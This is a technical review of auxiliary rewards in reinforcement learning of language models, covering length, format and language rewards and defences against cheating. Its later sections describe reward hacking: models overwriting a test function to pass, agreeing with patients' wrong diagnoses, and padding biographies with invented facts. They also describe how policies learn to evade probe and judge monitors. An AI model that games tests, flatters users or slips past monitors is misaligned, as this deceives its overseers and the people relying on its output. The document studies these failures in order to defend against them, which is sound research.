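Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition problems. Each answer could earn a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long during training.

With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline under GRPO, and the longest answer in each batch became much longer. Under GDPO, correctness kept improving and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

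The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On AIME, GDPO beat GRPO by 6.3 points on the first model, 2.9 on the second and 2.3 on the third. AIME has so few problems that 2.3 points corresponds to less than one problem. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the gain was 3.2 points for the smallest model and roughly half a point or less for the other two.

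Neither method matched the original models' accuracy on AIME. The length reward probably caused this, but Liu and colleagues report no run without it. In their earlier experiment with a hard cap, DeepSeek-R1-7B kept its AIME accuracy with the same 4,000-token limit. A short wrong answer received no reward in that experiment, but a full point in the later one. The settings differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that rewarding short wrong answers reduced accuracy more than the limit did.

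### Why a lower weight often fails

Liu and colleagues conclude that changing reward weights is an unreliable way to prioritise correctness over length when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight of correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often AIME answers exceeded the length limit. The share stayed between 2.1% and 2.5% under GRPO and never rose above 1.5% under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, raising the share to 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO.

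The example at the start of this section suggests why. With a length weight of w, the guess gets a reward of 0.02 + w and the long attempt gets 0.30, so guessing gets the higher reward whenever w is above 0.28. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 does not change which option gets more reward. In general, the weight has to be smaller than the amount by which a brief answer lowers the policy's chance of success. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, a weight of 0.1 is too high.

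GRPO's normalisation makes this worse because it cancels the length reward's weight in any group where every answer is wrong and only that reward varies. GDPO normalises each reward before applying the weights, so a lower weight does weaken the length signal relative to other groups in the batch.

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 raised AIME accuracy under GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the original 55.4%.

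### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

Separate normalisation gives correctness no priority over the other rewards. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregivers, notes that GDPO can give a positive advantage to an output that breaks a safety rule if its other rewards are high enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed variants of separate normalisation, attributes several of the failures to a diluted correctness signal, and recommends gating auxiliary rewards behind correctness. At least two of the runs also had technical problems, so they are weak evidence against the method.

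Liu and colleagues tested such a gate, giving the length reward only to correct answers within 4,000 tokens. With a length weight of w, a wrong answer earned 0, a correct answer over the limit earned 1, and a correct answer within it earned 1 + w. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-7B. At the start, the model's accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were over the limit.

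| Length reward goes to | Weight | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO over limit (%) | GDPO accuracy (%) | GDPO over limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Any short answer | 0.5 | 68.7 | 0.9 | 68.6 | 0.5 |
| Any short answer | 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Correct short answers | 1 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Correct short answers | 0.5 | 70.4 | 17.1 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
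| Correct short answers | 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

The gate raised accuracy in almost every comparison but also led to more long answers. With GDPO and a weight of 1, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the original model, while the share of AIME answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The gate also prevented most of the early drop in correctness.

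Gated GRPO with a weight of 0.5 reached the same average accuracy as gated GDPO with a weight of 1, so most of the accuracy gain did not require GDPO. But 17.1% of gated GRPO's answers were over the length limit, compared with 4.9% of gated GDPO's, so GDPO's main advantage was shorter answers at the same accuracy.

With the gate in place, lowering the weight w had a much more predictable effect. A short attempt now earns more expected reward than a long one only if its chance of success is more than 1/(1 + w) times the long attempt's. It has to be more than half as likely to succeed when w is 1, and more than 80% as likely when w is 0.25. Each reduction in w therefore reduces how much accuracy the policy can lose for brevity and still gain reward.

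Gating a length reward removes little of value because the reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, whereas gating a step score removes guidance on problems the policy rarely solves.

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code with a gated length reward, then added an ungated reward for programs that run without errors. Under GDPO, the extra reward reduced the share of faulty programs on all four benchmarks, on one of them from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four, so it is unclear whether the extra reward generally lowers accuracy.

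### How a token limit hid verbosity in CoRe

In the *DLER* experiments, an answer that exceeded the length limit lost its whole reward. A limit can have the opposite effect if the scoring program receives only the text before the cut. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at TikTok.

CoRe is a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries. When someone searches right after watching a video, it uses that video to infer what they probably mean. TikTok's relevance model then scores the rewritten query against videos that users clicked on, videos they were shown but ignored, and a few random ones. The reward is mainly the average score for clicked videos divided by the average for ignored ones, with a small extra factor for the random ones.

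The live search system used at most 30 tokens of a rewritten query, so training applied the same limit. The relevance model scored the first 30 tokens even if the rewriter had not finished. During a pilot, the rewriter exploited this reward in two ways.

- It added phrases covering several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favours overlapping keywords, and clicked videos tend to cover more topics than ignored ones. The extra phrases therefore raised the score for clicked videos while hardly affecting the score for ignored ones.
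- It ran into the token limit more and more often. This cost nothing, because an unfinished query kept the score of its first 30 tokens.

The reward kept improving throughout. The engineers discovered the problem because they were also tracking the average length and the share of queries that reached the limit, and both were rising. They then multiplied the original reward by two penalties:

r = r_base · min(25/L, 1)^0.05 · 0.98^cut,

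where L is the length in tokens and cut is 1 if the limit stopped the query and 0 otherwise. The first factor discourages added phrases, and the second makes reaching the limit costly.

Both penalties are very mild. A finished query of 28 tokens loses 0.6% of its reward, and a query cut off at the 30-token limit loses 2.9%. Wen and colleagues say that such small deductions add up when a policy's whole output becomes verbose. The training method probably also increases their effect. For each search, it samples 30 rewrites and usually trains the model to prefer the best two over the worst two, so a small deduction can change the ranking when scores are close.

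To measure the effect, they trained two versions on the same week of data and tested both on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share that reached the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Relevance to clicked videos divided by relevance to random ones | 11.38 | 11.83 |

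The rise of about 1.3% in the main reward is weak evidence of better queries, because that measure includes the penalties. The version trained without the penalties reached the length limit far more often, and the extra reward it lost for this in the test could explain the whole difference. The two relevance measures, which exclude the penalties, rose by about 5% and 4%, so limiting length seems to have improved the rewrites as well as shortening them. However, this was a single comparison, and it used the same relevance model that the policy had learned to exploit.

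Wen and colleagues now retrain the rewriter every week. They deploy a new version only if three reward measures improve and four measures outside the reward, including length and the share of outputs that reached the length limit, stay within set ranges. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed. Three of the other four failed because of the measures outside the reward.

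## Format and language-consistency rewards

Some auxiliary rewards are meant to make a model's output readable. A language-consistency reward encourages the model to reason in one language, and a format reward encourages it to put its reasoning and answer where a reader or a program can find them. Both have a natural maximum, so designers seldom limit them further. Comparing training runs with and without such a reward therefore shows how much the reward itself lowers the primary reward, separately from the effect of any cap or penalty.

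### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

DeepSeek-AI trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for accuracy and format only. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese in one response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the underlying model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially those two. The accuracy reward did not discourage mixing, because a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

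For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

R_language = (target-language words in the reasoning) / (all words in the reasoning).

If 150 of 200 words are in the target language, the language-consistency reward is 0.75. DeepSeek-AI added this reward directly to the others for both reasoning and general tasks.

The reward cannot exceed 1, but if a correct answer also earns 1, the bound from the first section gives no protection. A policy that raised its share from 0.75 to 1 would gain 0.25, enough to offset a 25-percentage-point drop in its chance of answering correctly.

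DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without the language-consistency reward. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark. The supplement plots these results as curves and does not state the size of the coding drop. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because people find the output more readable.

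Neither run capped the language reward, so the drop in coding performance, if it is more than noise, comes from the reward itself and not from a cap. The drop is not a sign of reward hacking, since the model did what the designers wanted. A cap at, say, 0.8 might have recovered some of the loss, but only by allowing a fifth of the words to be in another language.

### How much a model gains by switching language

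How much accuracy a language reward sacrifices depends on how much better the model reasons in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models with GRPO on school-level mathematics problems translated into five languages. Without a language reward, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from about 83% to 0.3%. Attempts in English succeeded more often, so they received positive advantages and became more common.

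The same model, when trained on Chinese problems, kept reasoning in Chinese. Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept reasoning in Korean until the researchers added harder problems, and then its share of Korean words fell from 94.0% to 14.5%.

A language-consistency reward kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose noticeably less than without the reward. The paper shows this result, too, only as a curve, though it gives numbers for other ways of keeping the model in Ukrainian.

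| Training method | Accuracy on Ukrainian problems (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Sampling from fewer likely tokens | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5 | 79.6 |

These methods lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points without any language reward. Much of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from reasoning in Ukrainian, whichever method enforces it, though less varied sampling also gives the policy fewer solutions to learn from.

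Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, compared languages more directly. They trained nine models in up to 11 languages and rewarded reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. The language reward was the same size in both versions, so the difference between them reflects the choice of language. On the languages used in training, English reasoning was better by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

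### Four sets of rewards for a Greek model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, started from a Qwen model that they had already taught to reason in Greek through supervised training. The model reasoned in Greek on 98% of Greek questions but left out the required answer line on 24% of them. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, it did so less than half the time.

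They trained four copies of this model with GRPO on the same 2,000 prompts, with the same random seed and number of steps. Only the rewards differed:

- The basic version rewarded correct answers, the requested answer line and finishing within the token limit.
- The language version also rewarded reasoning in the language of the question.
- The obedience version also rewarded following an explicit instruction about which language to reason in.
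- The control version received random rewards.

Earlier research had found that random rewards could produce much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning in this family of models, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided in advance to withdraw any result that the control matched. The table shows their results in per cent.

| Version | Accuracy | Reasons in Greek | Answer line missing | Switches to English when told | Switches to Greek when told |
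|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 73.7 | 97.98 | 24.1 | 44.8 | 83.7 |
| Random rewards | 74.0 | 98.06 | 22.1 | 44.1 | 83.8 |
| Basic | 77.2 | 98.22 | 2.5 | 48.8 | 84.7 |
| Language | 77.2 | 98.02 | 5.6 | 45.9 | 84.5 |
| Obedience | 77.0 | 98.27 | 2.8 | 53.9 | 85.7 |

The clearest effect is that the answer line was missing far less often in all three versions with real rewards, while in the control it was missing almost as often as before.

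The accuracy figures are much less informative. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one of their supervised training runs with different seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, so they do not claim the rise of about 3.5 points as a gain. The basic and language versions both scored 77.2%, but this does not prove that the language reward had no effect on accuracy, because variation this large would hide a slight loss like the one in DeepSeek-AI's experiment.

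The language reward also had almost nothing to correct, because the basic version kept reasoning in Greek without it, unlike Llama in Ukrainian. One likely reason is that supervised training had left very few English attempts for GRPO to reinforce. Another is that English offered little advantage. In a controlled comparison on an earlier version of the model, the language of the reasoning changed accuracy by only 1.4 points, well within the noise. The training was also short, at 16,000 responses per version, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

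Any side effects of the language reward were small. The language version left out the answer line more often than the basic version and switched to English less often when told to. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the general pressure to match the question's language made the model less likely to follow the instruction, even though the reward on those prompts favoured the requested language. With one run per version, either difference could be due to chance.

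The direct reward for obedience raised compliance with the instruction to use English by 9.1 points. This missed the target set in advance, which was a rise of at least 15 points to a compliance rate of at least 60%.

### Attacking a reward before training

Fixing a flawed reward after training does not undo what the policy has already learned from it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore attacked their own reward before they trained anything. They wrote a suite of 28 tests, most of them responses designed to earn a high score without deserving it. These included:

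- an answer line with no reasoning
- fluent Greek filler with no calculation, and a version ten times as long
- a spray of numbers or candidate answers, in the hope that the checking program would pick the right one
- English reasoning hidden inside a code block, which the language check ignored
- pairs of responses that obeyed and disobeyed a language instruction, where the disobedient one had to score lower.

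Building the suite exposed three exploits in the draft reward. The paper describes only one, in which fluent text with no calculation earned full marks. A language-consistency reward based on the share of words in the target language, like DeepSeek-AI's, has a similar weakness. If half of a 200-word response is in the wrong language, adding 200 words of filler in the target language raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75.

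They responded with two conditions. A response earns the rewards for behaviour, such as using the right language, only if its reasoning contains an intermediate value other than the final answer. A minimum length would not have worked, because the longer filler would have passed. The language rewards also require a minimum number of letters after the program has removed code and formulas, so a few Greek words around a block of code do not count as Greek reasoning. Neither condition guarantees good reasoning, and an irrelevant number might still pass as an intermediate value.

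The suite also covered the correctness check. In Greek, 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, and 3,5 means three and a half. An earlier scoring program had read 114.200 as 114.2 and would have read 3,5 as 35. As a reward, it would have penalised correct answers in Greek notation and might have rewarded wrong ones.

Attacks of this kind cannot find every fault. In a pilot run, the reward program never received the language instruction, so it gave every response zero for obedience and raised no error. The researchers now check before a run that the training data includes prompts with language instructions, and check at the end that those prompts reached the reward program. They also store every response with its score for each term, so they can trace a suspicious number to the text that produced it.

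### When a format reward is safe

A format reward often supports the primary reward, because the grading program has to find an answer before it can grade it. Before reinforcement learning, the Greek model scored 83.3% on mathematics overall but 95.8% on the problems where it gave the requested answer line. The original Qwen model scored 96.0% on the same measure, so most of the apparent loss from supervised training came from failures to follow the answer format.

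*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more extreme case in legal reasoning. After training with a proxy reward that favoured long responses, a model gave its answer in the required format on 10.9% of 320 test questions, down from 90.0%. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Among the questions the model still answered, 65.7% of its answers were right, up from 55.6% before training, so the drop in format compliance accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The model may have run out of tokens before reaching the answer, or it may have learned not to answer.

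A yes-or-no format reward is usually safe when it is easy to satisfy and small compared with the primary reward. Models learn simple formats quickly, and once every output in a group has the right format, the format reward cancels out of GRPO's advantages and no longer affects training. A graded reward, such as a step score or the share of words in the target language, can keep varying between outputs, so the policy can exploit it for much longer.

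In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), training on a format reward alone improved mathematics scores as much as training on correctness for the first 15 steps. The paper attributes about 85% of this early improvement to learning the format. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved, even after 100 steps.

The size of a format reward matters less when the required format doesn't make the task harder. DeepSeek-AI weighted format and accuracy equally when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the model's score on the AIME competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model only had to put its reasoning between two tags, so it could earn both rewards at once.

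A large format reward is also less risky when guesses are often right. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They gave a reward of 0.5 for a response in the right format and another 1 for a correct prediction. On a yes-or-no question, a policy that guesses will still get some predictions right, so most groups of sampled responses contain both right and wrong answers, and the primary reward can still guide training.

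### When a policy settles for the format

A format reward becomes risky when the policy rarely solves the task and serious attempts are less likely than quick guesses to end in the right format. Suppose a long attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5% of the time but finishes in the right format only 70% of the time, because it often runs out of tokens. A quick guess succeeds 1% of the time and always has the right format. With a format weight of w, the average reward is 0.05 + 0.7w for the long attempt and 0.01 + w for the guess.

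| Format weight | Long attempt | Quick guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

Guessing becomes the better choice once the weight w exceeds about 0.13. Even a smaller weight may not be safe in training, because GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weighting, as it does for length rewards.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured failures of this kind. Its search produced 50 reward functions, three of which gave results far below the baseline. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

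| Reward | F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rewards only | 0.609 | not given |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 0.172 | 9.4 |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, +1 otherwise | 0.105 | 5.5 |
| A trade-off between efficiency and accuracy | 0.059 | 3.0 |

Under the efficiency reward, the policy wrote almost no reasoning and then gave an arbitrary number. Gating this reward on correctness made no difference, because correct answers almost never occurred early in training. The reward for keeping the answer out of the reasoning was meant to prevent copying, but the policy learned never to write the correct value while working on the problem. The paper attributes all three failures to strong penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct, and that dominated training before the policy had learned a better strategy.

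Dobler and colleagues avoided this problem by gating both auxiliary rewards on correctness. A correct answer earned 1, and only correct answers could earn a further 0.5 each for format and for reasoning in the chosen language. In preliminary experiments with less widely used languages, training had collapsed or the models had overfitted to the format reward. With gating, training was reliable across models and languages, although the paper reports no full comparison with an ungated version.

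A gate like this works only if the policy gives some correct answers from the start. Dobler and colleagues began every task at its lowest difficulty and raised the difficulty only when more than 70% of the last 32 responses were correct. They also rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where the starting model used that language in at least 2.5% of its responses, since GRPO cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears in its samples.

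## Penalties for detected cheating in coding tasks

In coding tasks, the policy can sometimes exploit the primary reward itself. A program scores the policy's code by running it against a set of tests, and if the policy can alter those tests, wrong code can earn as much as right code. Capping the auxiliary terms cannot prevent this (see the first section). Developers can add a detector that flags answers that seem to cheat, and either subtract a penalty from the rewards of flagged answers or drop those answers from training. The penalty is another reward term, so it can also have side effects.

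### A test function that the model can overwrite

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. Each prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests. If the model's answer defined a function with that name, it replaced the real one, so the model could pass without solving the problem. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

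The experiment first ran in December 2025, with three training runs per method. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Without a defence, the model found the loophole in every run, usually after 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models cheated in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the loophole closed. They measured coding accuracy on problems without the loophole, so cheating could not raise it.

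### Penalising and dropping

Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to a problem, of which one is correct, ten are honest failures and five are cheats. The table shows the advantages when a perfect detector flags all five cheats.

| Answer | No defence | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 4 | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.29 | 3.87 | 3.37 | 3.16 |
| Cheat | 1.29 | −0.26 | −0.94 | none |
| Honest failure | −0.77 | −0.26 | 0.13 | −0.32 |

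A penalty makes cheating less likely. Dropping only stops training from reinforcing it.

In the 2025 experiment, a perfect detector with a penalty of 3 reduced cheating to about 0%, and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also led to higher coding accuracy than training with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues had not expected this and have no firm explanation. One possibility they suggest is that cheating goes together with poor reasoning.

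The result for dropping detected cheats did not hold in a larger experiment with ten models, each trained for 400 updates, twice as long as before. Cheating took over in four of the ten runs, even though the detector removed every cheat. It did not remove answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, because these did not count as cheating. They earned the full reward, so training reinforced replacing the function. A penalty can counteract this because it discourages replacing the function whenever the answer is a cheat.

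### Imperfect detectors

The researchers simulated weaker detectors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. They also tested two realistic detectors: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language model acting as a judge.

In the 2025 experiment, less accurate detectors led to lower coding accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 for dropping and 0.75 for penalties. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with dropping scored 2.3 points higher than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This makes sense because, under dropping, a false alarm only removes a correct answer from training, whereas a penalty of 3 treats it as a failure.

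Penalizing detected cheats stopped cheating more reliably than dropping the flagged answers from training. Cheating rose above 20% in one run with a penalty and in four with dropping. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of cheats. A penalty based on it still gave some protection, while dropping the answers it flagged failed in two of three runs. Dropping can also leave too few answers to learn from. In one run the detector removed more than half of them, and the cheats it missed came to dominate the updates within a few steps.

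The realistic detectors did much worse in the larger experiment. Under a penalty of 3, most runs ended in cheating with both the probe and the judge, Qwen3-235B. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, although they were no more accurate. Their errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn, whereas a policy can learn to write cheats that a real detector misses. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work during training. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, scored about the same as Qwen3-235B on a fixed set of answers, but the models trained with it reached a coding accuracy of 19.4%, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B.

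In 2025, there was no cheating under a probe-based penalty. The later results probably differed mainly because of the probe's training data. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating in the same kind of coding task, while the later one was trained on general examples of deception. When the researchers again trained a probe on cheats from the coding task, it was highly effective. However, a designer who has such examples already knows about the loophole and may be able to close it.

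### How large the penalty has to be

One of the 2025 runs shows how a penalty can fail even with a good detector. The detector was 90% accurate and the penalty was 3, equal to the reward for correctness. A caught cheat therefore earned only the format reward of 0.5, and a missed one earned the full 3.5. On average, a cheat earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest failure earned a reward of 0.5, so cheating still brought more reward on problems the policy could not solve. After about 100 updates, the policy cheated in roughly 20% of its answers.

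With a penalty of λ, cheating earns an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9λ. This is less than 0.5 only if λ is more than 3/0.9, or about 3.33. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1.

The calculation so far ignores false alarms. Suppose the detector flags a share d of cheats and a share f of honest answers, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − fλ on average and the cheat earns 3.5 − dλ, so honesty pays better if

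λ > 3(1 − p)/(d − f).

If the detector is no better than chance, d equals f and no penalty is large enough. The table applies the formula to problems the policy never solves (p = 0), using detection rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Detector | Cheats flagged (%) | Honest answers flagged (%) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90 | 10 | 3.75 |
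| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 67.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13 | 0.8 | 24.6 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 88 | 39.7 | 6.2 |

All of these are above the standard penalty of 3. The lenient probe needs a smaller penalty than the strict one, even though it flags 40% of honest answers, because it catches far more cheats. In the experiments, too, detectors set to catch more cheats suppressed cheating better despite the extra false alarms.

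The formula describes incentives and does not predict individual runs. With the 90% detector and a penalty of 3, Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, well above the 0.8 for cheating. Their estimate, 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 3, assumes that the policy solved about 35% of problems when cheating began to spread. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the incentive to cheat depends on how often the policy solves that problem. By the formula, cheating still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

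### What larger penalties cost

Raising the penalty makes every false alarm more harmful. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are honest, three of them are correct, and the detector wrongly flags one of the correct ones.

| Answer | Advantage with a penalty of 3 | Advantage with a penalty of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, not flagged | 2.65 | 1.88 |
| 1 correct, flagged | −0.38 | −2.98 |
| 13 wrong | −0.38 | −0.06 |

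With the smaller penalty, the flagged answer counts as one more failure. The larger penalty makes it by far the most discouraged answer in the group and also weakens the training signal from the other two correct answers.

If all 16 answers to a problem fail without cheating and the detector wrongly flags one, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it out. The flagged answer always gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get 0.26. The policy then learns from that problem only to avoid what the detector flags.

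Wong and colleagues tested penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6. The penalty of 1.5 did not reduce cheating. When the penalty was proportional to the detector's score, with a maximum of 6, 40% of runs collapsed and the policy stopped trying to solve the problems. In this version, nearly every answer lost some reward, and the average deduction was close to the reward for a correct answer. The detector often wrongly flagged serious attempts as cheating, so the policy could earn more by making no attempt than by trying honestly and failing.

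Easier problems can strengthen the incentive for honesty without a larger penalty, because they raise p, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. When the starting model could solve 20% of the problems, all undefended runs ended in cheating. On an easier set, where it could solve 49%, cheating took over in 60% of runs and began about 70 updates later on average. Training for twice as long hardly changed the results.

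The formula can't explain the effect in undefended runs, because without a penalty a cheat always earns at least as much as an honest attempt. GRPO's comparison of rewards within each group probably matters, because one successful cheat among 15 failures has an advantage of 3.87, while one among 15 correct answers has an advantage of 0.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the test function. Both models tried to cheat at first, mostly failed, turned to honest solutions, and went back to cheating when those seldom succeeded. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner.

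### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also tested their methods on medical advice. They added a leading question to each patient's message. The question suggested a correct diagnosis half the time and a wrong one otherwise. An answer consistent with a physician's reference answer earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, to imitate a judge that favours flattery.

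A correct answer always earns more than a flattering wrong one, but a policy that agrees with every patient averages 0.75 (half of 1 plus half of 0.5), which is more than honest answers would earn on questions the policy usually gets wrong. Without a defence, the model learned to agree with patients more often, even when they were wrong.

At first, a penalty based on the probe made no difference, and one based on the judge helped only somewhat. The researchers then lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more cheats, used easier training questions, and either switched to a more capable judge or, for the probe, dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. Compared with no defence, the improved probe reduced wrong answers that agreed with the patient by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, both to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy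 fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

The small loss in performance with the probe is surprising, because at its lower threshold the probe flagged 48% of honest answers in a test before training. Using easier questions may have made up for some of the lost training data.

A third task, writing short biographies, shows that a capped reward may still need a detector. The model earned reward for accuracy, writing quality and detail. The detail score was the number of factual claims, true or false, divided by 15 and capped at 1. When detail had double weight, the model filled its biographies with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 before training to 0.96, while the share of claims that the fact-checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. With equal weights, training raised that share to 49%.

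The best judge reduced the rate of such biographies by 86.2 points, while the best probe reduced it by only 9. In training, the probe caught about 30% of the cheats that emerged.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that the best of these defences matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. After the larger experiments, Wong and colleagues concluded that no method had fully stopped cheating without affecting performance.

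### Asking for the cheat during training

Inoculation prompting doesn't need a detector. During training, developers use a prompt that instructs the model to exploit the loophole or describes doing so as acceptable. They then remove this text before using the model, hoping that it won't cheat without it.

In the 2025 experiment, inoculation prompting protected modestly, and its effect varied a lot between runs. Some models rarely cheated once the instruction was removed, while others cheated almost as much as undefended models. The prompt that explicitly described the loophole gave the most protection but also lowered coding accuracy the most.

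*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much cleaner result from a task in which models write arithmetic expressions and can alter the program that checks them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. That prompt also described the loophole explicitly, which may be why the models rarely cheated without it. The designer has to know the loophole to write such a prompt, as with a probe trained on known cheats.

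### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang developed a detector that needs no examples of cheating in code. They wrote pairs of sentences about subjects other than code, with one sentence describing someone gaming a measure and the other describing someone doing the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. Their method, Advantage Modification, scores each answer by how strongly its activations point in this direction and lowers the reward of answers that score above the group's average.

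If r is the original reward and z is the answer's shortcut score in standard deviations above the average, the two versions for positive z are

- additive: r − αz
- multiplicative: r·(1 − α·σ(z)).

α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the sigmoid. With α = 2, the additive version lowers the reward for a successful cheat with z = 1 from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure with a below-average score. The multiplicative version lowers the cheat's reward to about −1.6.

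The strength α matters for the same reason as the size of a penalty. With α = 1, the multiplicative version gives the same cheat a reward of 0.94, again more than an honest failure receives. In tests after training, Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2, and higher values made little further difference.

The table gives the results for α = 2 as percentages. The judge is Claude Haiku 4.5, with a general instruction to look for attempts to exploit the tests.

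| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no defence | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Loophole, penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
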